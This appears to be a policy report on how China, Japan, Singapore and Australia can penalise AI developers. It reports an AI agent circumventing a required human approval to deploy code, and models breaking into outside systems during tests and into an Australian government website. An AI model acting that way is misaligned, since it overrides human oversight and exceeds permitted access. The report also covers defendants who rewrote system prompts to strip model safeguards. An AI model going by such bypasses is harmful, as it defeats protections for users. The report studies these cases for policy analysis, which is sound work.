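The harshest punishments have come from criminal law. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison sentences of four years and a year and a half for two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app that produced obscene conversations. The court changed the offence from producing obscene materials for profit to producing and disseminating them, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

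The defendants had connected the app to a language model from outside China and rewritten its system prompts (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) to get around its moral restrictions. The app attracted about 116,000 registered users and took in 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them, from 141 of the users, as obscene.

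A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reached a similar result over an image and chat service. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) reports that six people received fines and sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Their leader, a former AI programmer at a large games company, had helped bypass a base model's restrictions on sexual content. The service produced more than 370,000 still images but earned only about 170,000 yuan.

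The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that the defendants were producers of the images because users could act only within a system the defendants had built, and the defendants had real control over what the model produced. The judge explained that the general-purpose model came with filters and so was not itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had deliberately turned it into one.

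The two cases show that a Chinese court can treat disabling a model's safeguards as part of a serious crime. Prison is a far stronger deterrent than the AI rules' own fines. The maximum ordinary fine under the new companion rules, 100,000 yuan, would have been less than 3% of Alien Chat's fees. But the defendants set out to sell obscene material, which was already illegal. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen would have had no such purpose, and the model might never have given anyone that help, so these convictions offer little support for prosecuting the missed test.

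### Do takedowns and interviews deter more than fines?

The CAC may have more power over companies than its fines suggest. It can order app stores to remove a product, refuse to accept a filing or summon a company's head to an official interview. A chatbot maker that loses a month of downloads could easily lose more than 200,000 yuan. The company also has to deal with the same regulator over its next product, so it has a reason to cooperate even when the penalty is small.

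Filing requirements can also make breaches easier to discover. The provider of a covered companion service must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial offices review the reports, can inspect the company in person, and can order an assessment if a provider skipped one. App stores must check the paperwork before listing an app. Officials can therefore spot a missing assessment without a leak or a complaint. For general AI services, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that officials may take down a public service that has not completed its filing, particularly if it has many users or generates illegal content.

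The large platforms seem to respond to enforcement. The regulator says that during its 2026 campaign, the makers of the Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie chatbots tightened their checks on training material and output, and phone makers' app stores rechecked apps they already listed. However, the regulator is reporting on its own campaign, and the number of deleted posts does not measure how many violations companies avoided because they feared punishment.

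OCPL, a more independent source, found that recurring campaigns provided some deterrence that the written rules could not yet provide, but compliance remained uneven. In early June 2026, after another campaign had begun, many clearly AI-generated videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote still had no labels. Rednote alone receives over 9 million posts a day, whereas an earlier campaign had removed 960,000 items in two months across all the platforms it covered. OCPL concluded that regulators mainly try to keep violations within a tolerable range. That may be enough for misleading videos, since a few more do limited additional harm, but a single stolen frontier model could be much more damaging.

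Campaigns are also hard to reconcile with the State Council's notice on penalties, which told agencies to avoid "campaign-style" enforcement. The notice also asked them to apply the rule that lets them waive punishment for a first violation if the consequences are minor and the offender promptly corrects it. This leniency is sensible for a small website that forgets a label, but a frontier developer might also be able to use it by skipping an assessment and completing it only when asked.

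For public services and the content they produce, takedowns and interviews probably deter companies more than the fines in the AI rules. ByteDance is unlikely to worry about 100,000 yuan, but it would certainly worry about losing Jianying. The argument is much weaker for frontier safety. The companion assessment has to cover training data, users in crisis, minors, elderly people and complaints, among other things, but it does not specifically require developers to check whether a model could assist with a weapon or resist human control. A developer can therefore pass it without having looked into either danger. An app store also cannot remove a model that only the company's engineers use.

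The CAC might still summon a developer over a dangerous internal model, even without a specific duty to cite. The developer would probably listen, because China's government has more informal influence over its companies than most governments do. Informal pressure could help in an emergency that officials already know about, but it would offer little protection against one that a company has kept secret. Developers also could not know in advance which tests officials would demand.

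### Frontier duties that remain advice

Chinese experts have considered these dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, discusses the risks that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced AI. It recommends keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data, installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, and creating a system of safety assessment. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as influential but non-binding, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it.

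China's frameworks include testing for dangerous weapons capabilities and keeping models under human control, but the binding AI rules do not make either a specific duty. Incident reporting is partly binding because the Cybersecurity Law covers attacks and similar events. In September 2025, TC260, China's main AI standards body, published broader guidelines for AI emergencies, with four severity levels and a procedure for notifying regulators. AI Safety in China found that the guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but not other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Practice guidelines like these cannot create a fine under the penalty law.

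The remaining duties barely appear in the generative AI measures, which don't require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Article 19 requires providers to give government inspectors technical support and explain their training data and algorithms, but it doesn't mention independent evaluators. Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities, but it doesn't protect employees who report a danger.

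New ethics rules from April 2026 come closer to regulating research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the effect will probably depend on standards that officials have yet to write. Unlike the public-service rules, the ethics rules could make someone consider a model's dangers before it exists. But a review does not necessarily include any particular test, and a company's own committee may be reluctant to stop an important project.

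Advice can become law fairly quickly in China. The rules on AI labels grew in six years from a short provision on audio and video into detailed duties with a mandatory standard. Sheehan and Singer expect the safety framework to influence technical standards and possibly regulation in the same way. They also note that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, so binding rules on weapons and loss of control may take longer than the rules on labels did.

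A national AI law could set larger penalties, but the government has been considering one for years. The State Council listed a draft in its 2023 legislative plan. Three groups of legal scholars have since published unofficial drafts, the most recent by a group at Nanjing University in April 2026. That 13-page draft would ban some uses of AI, place duties on developers and leave most of the details to later rules.

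That same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The articles did not announce a decision, and the government has not given up on AI legislation.

China could raise its fines without a complete AI law. The State Council could issue a regulation on frontier models or approve a larger fine in a departmental rule. Either text would also have to specify which tests a developer must run and cover models the public cannot yet use.

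## What can Japan do to a developer that ignores its AI law?

Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) contains no penalties, not even the warnings and suspensions that Chinese officials can use. It is mainly a plan for getting more AI built and used in Japan. It creates a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, requires a national AI plan and gives businesses a general duty to cooperate with the government. It has been fully in force since 1 September 2025.

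In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would punish some uncooperative developers. Until the Diet, Japan's parliament, passes it, an official who wants to punish a developer has to use an older law.

### The duty to cooperate

Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with the AI measures of national and local governments. The Act uses the softer "endeavor to cooperate" only for research institutions (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8), although the Future of Privacy Forum paraphrases the duty on businesses that way too. A company that trains models might claim to be a research institution, which only has to try to cooperate, but the claim would be weak for any developer with customers, because Article 7 covers everyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in their business.

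The duty to cooperate is firm but vague. The Act sets no deadline for answering officials, doesn't list the documents a company must hand over and doesn't mention access to models. A developer that answered late and left out the important parts could still claim it had cooperated. Refusing outright would breach Article 7, but the Act sets no penalty for doing so.

A developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities does not breach the Act, because the Act doesn't require the test. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, and the government issued a set in December 2025. Those guidelines are voluntary, as are the older AI Guidelines for Business. In August 2026 the government added draft rules urging developers to disclose how they collect training data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*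 describes these rules as not legally binding.

### What Article 16 allows

Article 16 tells the government to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. The government then gives guidance, advice and information to companies and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The article doesn't authorise officials to enter an office, demand a document or order a company to withdraw a model. Article 25 lets the cabinet headquarters ask private companies for help when it has a particular need, but not require it.

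The law was meant partly to help the government get information. Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reported that the government's expert panel wanted a legal basis for seeking information from companies in Japan and abroad. The panel wanted regulation only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The Act therefore lets officials ask for information but gives them no power to compel companies to provide it.

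The Act has no article on publicly naming a company that refuses, though lawyers and commentators often say the government can do so. Chambers says the government may disclose relevant information, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that the government would probably have the authority to name companies in serious cases. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) wrote more cautiously that people had suggested naming in policy discussions but no formal mechanism existed yet. The government would have to rely on the "other necessary measures" in Article 16, or a minister could simply mention the company at a press conference.

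Naming a company to punish it might also face a legal obstacle. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, administrative guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat anyone unfavourably for not following it. A factual statement meant to warn the public is easier to defend.

### How the government has used its powers

The first studies the government published, in September 2025, were general ones on deepfake pornography and the use of AI in recruitment. Bird & Bird's *Japan's AI Governance* (2025) notes that officials had commissioned both studies before the cabinet headquarters existed, and that they planned more, including one on safety measures in AI development.

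Two disputes with American companies followed. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement by Sora 2, a video generator whose users were making clips that resembled famous anime and game characters. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, suggested that the government could invoke the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not act voluntarily. OpenAI had already said it would give rights holders more control over their characters, so it is hard to tell how much the request added.

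The second dispute concerned Grok, which people were using on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people. On 16 January 2026 the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that the government had asked X Corp for immediate improvements and had received no response (The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns*, 2026). Japan threatened "all possible measures" against the company (Kwaak, *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, 2026). Under the AI law those measures were largely limited to investigation and formal guidance (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026). X restricted such images that month, but many other governments were pressing it too, and some could impose fines.

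The best evidence on refusals comes from a Cabinet Office working group, which wrote in November 2026 that officials had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The group did not identify the businesses or the investigations, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*, so it is unclear whether X was among them. The government did not use even the mild sanction of naming these companies in the document where it complained about them.

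### The personal information law

Oh-Ebashi lists personal data, copyright and consumer laws among those that already apply to AI. AI戦略会議, the government's AI strategy council, had likewise recommended combining existing laws with guidelines. Of these laws, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information gives a regulator the clearest route from a polite request to a criminal penalty. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces it, can demand reports and inspect premises, and then has four steps available:

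1. **Guidance or advice.** The commission can tell a company how to handle personal data without first finding a violation.
2. **Recommendation.** If a company has broken certain rules and people's rights need protection, the commission can recommend that it stop or correct the problem.
3. **Order.** If the company does not follow the recommendation without good reason, and serious harm to people's rights is imminent, the commission can order it to comply. In some urgent cases the commission can issue an order without a recommendation.
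4. **Criminal penalty.** A person who disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. The company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

For most violations, the criminal penalty is for disobeying an order from the commission, not for the original misuse of data. A developer could collect data unlawfully, wait for the commission to notice, and avoid the penalty by complying with its order. Some violations are crimes even without an order, such as stealing or supplying a personal database for illicit gain.

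The commission cannot impose a fine itself under these steps, whereas its counterparts in Italy and South Korea have fined AI developers. In January 2026, the commission proposed administrative fines for serious violations involving large amounts of personal data. An assessment of Japan's current powers should count only the older penalties until there is confirmation that the Diet has enacted this reform and set a start date.

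The proposed fine would roughly equal what the company gained from the violation. A fine deters a company if p × F ≥ G, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and G is the gain. If the fine equals the gain, this holds only when punishment is certain. A company with an even chance of escaping punishment would still expect to keep half of its gain. The fine would deter companies that profit from selling data better than the present law does, but it would still be a weak deterrent where violations are hard to detect.

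The commission's best-known action against an AI developer went no further than the first step, a caution to OpenAI about ChatGPT in June 2023. It told the company not to collect sensitive personal information, such as medical histories, without consent, and to reduce the amount of such information in the data it gathered for training. It also asked OpenAI to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. The commission warned that it might take further action if it had new concerns, but announced no finding of a violation and no penalty.

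This law applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan while offering them goods or services, so it covered OpenAI before the company had an office in Tokyo. But it regulates only the handling of personal data, so the commission could not have acted if OpenAI had merely skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Misleading claims and defective products

Japan's law against misleading representations could apply to a developer that advertises safety work it never did. Suppose a company tells consumers that outside experts test every version of its chatbot, when nobody does. The Consumer Affairs Agency could order the company to stop making the claim and to pay a surcharge, normally 3% of the product's sales over up to three years. For a chatbot with sales of 10 billion yen a year, the surcharge for three years would be 900 million yen, far more than the maximum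 fine under the personal information law.

The agency would first have to show that the claim made the service look significantly better to consumers than it was, in a way that could influence their choice. An advertisement might well meet that test, but a technical safety framework that only researchers and officials read probably would not. The law would not apply to a developer that promised nothing.

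The Product Liability Act makes manufacturers pay for death, injury or damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. But it covers only manufactured or processed movable goods, which include a robot with a language model inside but generally not a chatbot on a website. Because the act compensates victims after an accident, Japan cannot use it to punish a developer for a missed test that has not yet hurt anyone.

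### Users go to court, developers get requests

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had used generative AI services to write malware. He had no programming background and had put the program together from their answers. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. In April 2025 Tokyo police arrested four people accused of selling posters of obscene AI-generated images online. None of these people had developed the underlying general-purpose models.

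| Date | Conduct | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Collecting personal data for ChatGPT | Developer | Caution |
| October 2024 | Writing malware with AI | User | Suspended prison sentence |
| April 2025 | Selling obscene AI-generated images | Users | Arrests |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 clips resembling protected characters | Developer | Request |
| January 2026 | Sexualised images made with Grok | Developer and platform | Request and investigation |

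Intent helps to explain the difference. A person commits the malware offence by creating a harmful program without good reason, intending it to run on someone else's computer. The man in Tokyo intended this, but a company whose chatbot answered his questions did not, even if better safeguards would have stopped him. Japan's offence of unauthorised computer access also depends on what the accused meant to do.

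Prosecutors could try to treat a developer as an accomplice, but the Supreme Court has made this difficult. In 2011 it upheld the acquittal of the programmer who wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and games illegally. The court accepted that a programmer could be guilty of aiding users' crimes, but only if the programmer knew of and accepted either a specific, imminent infringement or a high likelihood that more than an exceptional few would use the program illegally. A frontier model has millions of lawful users, and a developer that never tested it could say it didn't know of the danger.

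Japan also punishes professional negligence that causes death or injury. That offence does not require intent, so it might fit a careless release better. But prosecutors could use it only after someone was killed or injured, and they would have to prove that a particular person at the company could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

### Do companies comply anyway?

The main defence of Japan's approach is that companies there follow administrative guidance without being forced to. A Japanese bank or manufacturer deals with the same ministries for decades and needs them for licences, subsidies and contracts. It also has a reputation to protect with customers and business partners. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that being publicly identified as irresponsible may be a powerful deterrent in Japan, even if the law looks weak beside European fines.

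It is plausible that Japanese companies would comply with an official request, and such a request has practical advantages. A ministry can send one within days, without proving a violation, and can ask for precautions that no statute mentions. If the developer agrees, the public benefits without a court case. But quiet compliance leaves few records, so it is hard to check how often it happens.

Foreign developers train most of the models that matter here, and they are harder for Japan to influence. OpenAI has a Japanese business to protect and has at least engaged with officials there. X had not replied to the government by 16 January 2026, despite a worldwide scandal and a request from a cabinet minister. If a company sees Japan as a small part of its market, or provides its model from abroad with no Japanese staff, the ministry has little to offer or withhold.

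Some companies do not trust voluntary cooperation either. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not reach foreign services would burden only companies already taking precautions in Japan. Both have commercial reasons for their views, since Anthropic already does much of what it proposed and SB Intuitions competes with foreign models.

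The working group's admission that businesses had refused to cooperate is stronger evidence, because the government had an incentive to present its own law as a success. We don't know how many businesses refused or whether they were foreign. But even one refusal matters if it comes from a company with a dangerous model, and officials had found no way to deal with refusals under the existing Act.

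### The AI Safety Institute has no power to insist

Japan has technical experts who could examine a developer's model. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2024 to evaluate AI and develop methods for doing so. But the AI Promotion Act doesn't mention the institute or give it a right to enter a developer's premises or test an unreleased model. The institute can evaluate publicly available models, and others if the developer agrees.

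*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in July, promises to strengthen the institute "fundamentally". It calls for more technical staff, better facilities and proactive evaluation of frontier models that might threaten national security. It also calls for faster use of Article 16 and continuous review of the AI Promotion Act. More staff would help the institute find problems in the models it can access, but a developer could still refuse to give it access to others.

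### The bill outlined in November 2026

The review's working group first met on 28 October, and on 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that the government intends to submit to the Diet. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders, and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders.

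Under the working group's outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes, existing laws and guidelines would continue to govern most AI. The new duties would apply only to models capable of playing a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack, an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or major disruption from a model's unexpected behaviour. The outline gives no technical threshold for these models. It says foreign services should "naturally" be covered if people use them to a certain extent in Japan.

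The working group rejected direct penalties for what developers do or fail to do. It preferred "indirect" penalties for companies that ignore official demands for reports or official safety instructions. A developer that released a model without adequate precautions would break the proposed law, but it would face a penalty only if officials intervened and it refused to comply. As under the personal information law, a company could therefore wait for officials to intervene before complying.

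The outline gave no maximum penalty. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Other reports do not confirm those figures, but they are plausible because they match the penalties for disobeying an order under the personal information law. A 30 million yuan test, like the one in the Chinese example, would cost more than six times the maximum fine. A company could therefore save money by ignoring the order and paying the fine, but its managers might not want to risk prison.

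Google asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. If the Diet accepts the first request, the law will do little to make developers test a model before releasing it. If it accepts the second, officials may not hear about a near miss, such as a model that got out of its test environment but was caught in time.

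Anthropic wanted reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked for a system in which several countries would accept the same evaluation and report. That could save developers a lot of duplicated work, but Japan would then depend on the quality of checks done elsewhere.

Whatever the Diet decides on those points, the law is still likely to leave out models that developers use only internally. The outline refers to companies that provide AI services, and under it, coverage of foreign services depends on how much they are used in Japan. A model that an American developer runs only for its own engineers has no Japanese users, so the new duties would probably not apply to it, even if it could attack computers in Japan.

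## What stands behind Singapore's AI guidance?

Singapore gives companies a lot of advice about AI and free software for testing it, but it has no binding rule specifically for developers of frontier models. Japan's AI law at least obliges businesses to cooperate with officials. Singapore has no general AI law, so any penalty has to come from an older statute or one of the narrow ones parliament has passed since 2024.

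The Singapore Government has not ruled out going further. In its *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, it undertook to assess the need for "horizontal" legislation, which would cover AI in every sector. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament on 4 November 2026 that the government was working with industry on safeguards for AI agents and might eventually need a national registry of them, but Lau announced no binding rule.

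### What the guidance recommends

The government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in 2024. In January 2026 it added one for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision. The agent framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told parliament that the framework mainly advises organisations to have a human review high-stakes or irreversible actions before agents take them, and to tell users that they are dealing with an agent.

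Several testing programmes support the frameworks. AI Verify is a toolkit that helps companies check whether their systems are fair and robust. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms test AI applications for the companies that use them. By May 2026 they had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute evaluates models for safety risks. In July 2026 the government added transparency guidelines for chatbots. Their main recommendation is a plain-language "info card", which the minister, Josephine Teo, compared to a medicine label. Google and Meta said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

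The guidance covers five of the seven frontier duties in some form:

- **Testing** features throughout, but mostly as testing of finished applications. A bank in the sandbox might learn that its customer-service bot invents answers. It would not learn whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.
- **Incident reporting** has its own part in the 2024 framework, although companies choose whether to set up a reporting process.
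- **Securing model weights** falls under the Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, which the government released in October 2024.
- **Keeping models under control** is the main purpose of the agent framework. Its advice could apply to a developer's internal use as well, if the developer runs agents at an office in Singapore.
- **Access for outside evaluators** exists through the sandbox, for companies that volunteer.

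To complete the info card, providers explain their safety practices, which is much less demanding than publishing and following a framework for catastrophic risks. Neither model framework treats protection for staff who report dangers as a main subject.

### Which laws could supply a penalty

The government's answer to those who find the guidance too soft is that other laws already apply to AI. MDDI (2025) cited the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, along with statutes for specific risks. The table compares the six laws that most obviously affect AI companies.

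| Law | What it deals with | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Mishandling of personal data | Organisations that hold the data |
| Cybersecurity Act | Security of the systems behind essential services | Owners of those systems and designated providers |
| Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act | Unfair treatment of consumers | Businesses that sell to them |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams and other crimes committed online | Online services and the people who misuse them |
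| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Harassment, intimate image abuse and other listed harms | People who cause the harm and services that carry it |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Manipulated content showing candidates | People who publish it as election advertising |

None of the six is about dangerous model capabilities, so none obviously punishes a developer for skipping a test for biological weapons.

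The data protection law has the longest record of penalties. The Personal Data Protection Commission has published its decisions since 2016, and Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure* cites penalties totalling S$1 million in the case of SingHealth, a public healthcare group. The 30 million yuan test in the Chinese example would cost more than five times that. A S$1 million penalty would therefore not deter a developer from skipping a precaution as expensive as the test, even if the penalty were certain, although the commission might demand more from a richer company.

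This commission can also give its guidance more force than the AI frameworks have. Lee (2026), in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, reported that the commission thinks companies should tell people specifically when they use personal data this way, and not rely on broad privacy notices. The government released advisory guidelines on personal data in generative AI the same month. The guidelines are only advice, but they concern a statute that the commission enforces, so a company that ignores them risks being found in breach of it. The agent framework has no statute of its own.

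Cybersecurity law fits the theft of model weights better than a developer's failure to run a safety test. Its duties apply to the computer systems behind essential services such as power and healthcare. Lim writes that designated "foundational" providers can also face codes, standards and incident-reporting duties, wherever they host the service. Training a frontier model does not by itself put a company in either group. A developer that also runs a designated cloud service could have duties for that service, but they would not obviously cover a model on its research servers. The cyber agency is reviewing whether its standards should cover other systems, such as networks connected to critical ones, according to Rajah & Tann's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI*. That change would still leave out a laboratory with no connection to an essential service. The Computer Misuse Act, Singapore's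 law against hacking, could apply more easily to a thief than to a careless developer.

Consumer law applies however a company provides its service, as Teo stressed at the launch of the agent framework, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. That law could help subscribers whose service differed from what the developer had promised.

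### Suing after an accident

MDDI also relies on ordinary lawsuits. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and technology, examines how such lawsuits might work. IMDA brought together more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community for the paper. Most thought that contract and negligence law, with some adaptation, could handle many accidents involving AI agents.

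They were less confident that victims could prove their cases. A claimant might have to work out whether the fault lay with the user's instructions, a tool the agent had called or the model itself, and the developer might refuse to hand over its code. In one real case, an agent fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to put the fix into live software. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval. Some members thought companies could not foresee such behaviour. Others replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who gives them more freedom accepts the risk.

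The lawyers also disagreed about what a careful model developer would do. Some would expect only guardrails and tests for general problems such as bias, data leaks and invented answers, since a developer cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others would expect more, because developers have the most control over the model. A court that took the narrower view might not find a developer careless for omitting a weapons test.

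Strict liability would avoid that argument, but Singapore has few strict liability rules that fit. Its product liability rules cover only narrow categories of consumer goods, not losses from AI. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case that makes landowners liable when something dangerous escapes from their land, even if they were careful. An AI agent that leaves its test environment at least superficially resembles the burst reservoir in that case. Other members hesitated to call agents dangerous things, and Singapore courts do not have to accept the comparison.

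### Orders to platforms, talks with X

Singapore does enforce the laws it has. In July 2025 its financial regulator imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions, an average of about S$3 million each. In September 2025 the authorities issued Meta the first directive of its kind under the Online Criminal Harms Act, over impersonation scams. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. Directives are orders to act, not fines, but they show that Singapore is willing to instruct some of the world's largest companies.

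Meta and Google also train advanced AI models, but the Act gave the authorities power over them because criminals misuse online services. The directives are therefore weak evidence that Singapore could make either company test a model.

The clearest test involving an AI product was the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people. In February 2026 MDDI (2026) told parliament that IMDA was "engaging X" and that X had already restricted such images worldwide. X is a designated social media service, so binding codes require it to limit users' exposure to harmful content and report on its measures every year. In a separate answer, MDDI (2026) said police had received no reports about Grok images as of January. An MP had asked about directions against X and a possible ban. The reply mentioned neither, although Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

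He Ting Ru, the opposition MP who had asked, returned to the issue in March, asking in *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI* (He, 2026) whether the government had taken any punitive action. That month the government was still studying whether chatbots needed safeguards, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt studying need for safeguards to curb harms of online games*. The government has announced no penalty against X over Grok, and none of the enforcement actions Lim describes punished a company for how it trained, tested or secured an AI model.

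### A new offence for each harm

When older laws prove too weak, Singapore tends to pass a short statute about one harm. In late 2024 parliament took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising. The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a customer's accounts if the police have reason to believe the customer is about to send money to a scammer. The online safety relief law lets victims of harms such as intimate image abuse seek redress through a new Online Safety Commission. Lim describes the common principle as regulating the harm, "whatever the technology behind it".

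The method has advantages. Each law is short, and companies can see what it forbids. Each also sets its own penalty, so officials don't have to stretch an old statute to cover the new offence. A narrow law is less likely than a general one to burden harmless uses of AI.

Its weakness is that someone usually has to be harmed first. Lim observes that the system moves fastest on harms citizens see most, such as scams. If a model helped a terrorist group release a pathogen, a statute passed five weeks later would be too late for the victims. The statute would also normally apply only to later conduct, so the model's developer would escape the new penalty.

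The election law partly answers this objection. Parliament passed it before the general election of May 2025, without waiting for a deepfake to decide an election. But legislators knew what a deepfake looked like and could describe the forbidden content in a few words. For a frontier model, the useful offence would be releasing it without a particular test, which somebody would have to specify. Officials consider this premature. Asked about compulsory filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

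Near misses might be enough to prompt legislation. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Parliament could respond as it did to the first deepfakes, with a narrow law on confining models during tests. But it knows about these events because the companies disclosed them. To deal with hidden dangers in the same way, Parliament would probably first have to pass a narrow law that requires companies to report incidents and penalises them for concealing any.

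### Why the government waits

The government mainly argues that risk depends on how people use a technology. MDDI (2026) told parliament in July that regulation should depend on the use, the nature of the harm and whether existing measures work. It said the government would act where those measures were inadequate and it could design a suitable response. Officials also say that voluntary frameworks let them test their assumptions before they legislate. Testing first is reasonable for agents, which have changed a great deal since the government published its first generative AI framework in 2024.

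Singapore also has limited leverage. Lim argues that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models through its own laws alone, and that predictable rules help it attract AI firms. Singapore relies on foreign models too. In July 2026 an MP asked how it would keep its access to them after an American order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and MDDI (2026) acknowledged that this access helped with uses such as advanced research. A government in that position may hesitate to threaten developers with large fines.

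The argument from size is weaker than it looks, though. Google DeepMind has a team in Singapore that works on Gemini, and Microsoft has a research laboratory there. A local law could require companies to secure model weights and control their models at such offices, even if it had no effect on a laboratory in California.

In May, an MP asked what would lead the government to turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry replied that it would keep monitoring and adjusting the framework, but named no trigger. Another MP asked whether it was considering strict liability for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. The ministry said it shared the concern and would study possible gaps in accountability (MDDI, 2026). Lim, who is broadly sympathetic to the government's approach, accepts that the approach has trouble dealing with failures in the underlying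 model and attacks from abroad, because there may be no Singapore company or sector regulator responsible for them.

Teo has moved some way towards the critics. In September 2026 the minister wrote that AI would "in time to come" need safety arrangements like those of civil aviation, with its thousands of standards and regulations, and that the hard work had to begin now. Aviation authorities wrote many of their rules after investigating crashes. Waiting for failures is riskier with AI, because a stolen frontier model could remain in use for years, whereas even a terrible crash is over within minutes.

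In October Teo called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, because malicious users could turn to openly available models (CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026)). Days later the government said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026)). Rules on how AI is used would mostly bind the banks, hospitals and other organisations that deploy it. A frontier developer would have new duties only if the government also regulated what happens before deployment.

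## Can Australia reach frontier developers under its existing laws?

Australia has no general AI law. Its privacy, consumer and online safety regulators can seek penalties of around A$50 million, and they have pursued several technology companies. But the laws they enforce mostly protect people in Australia who use a service or whose data a company holds. A model that a developer runs inside its own offices abroad may affect neither group.

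In June 2026 a model of that kind broke into an Australian government website. By November ministers had promised a new AI regulator with its own penalties, less than a year after deciding to rely on existing laws.

### How the guardrails came and went

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) described Australia's regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department observed that Australia had few rules on how companies develop AI, although it had such rules for gene and nuclear technology. Most respondents to an earlier consultation thought voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings.

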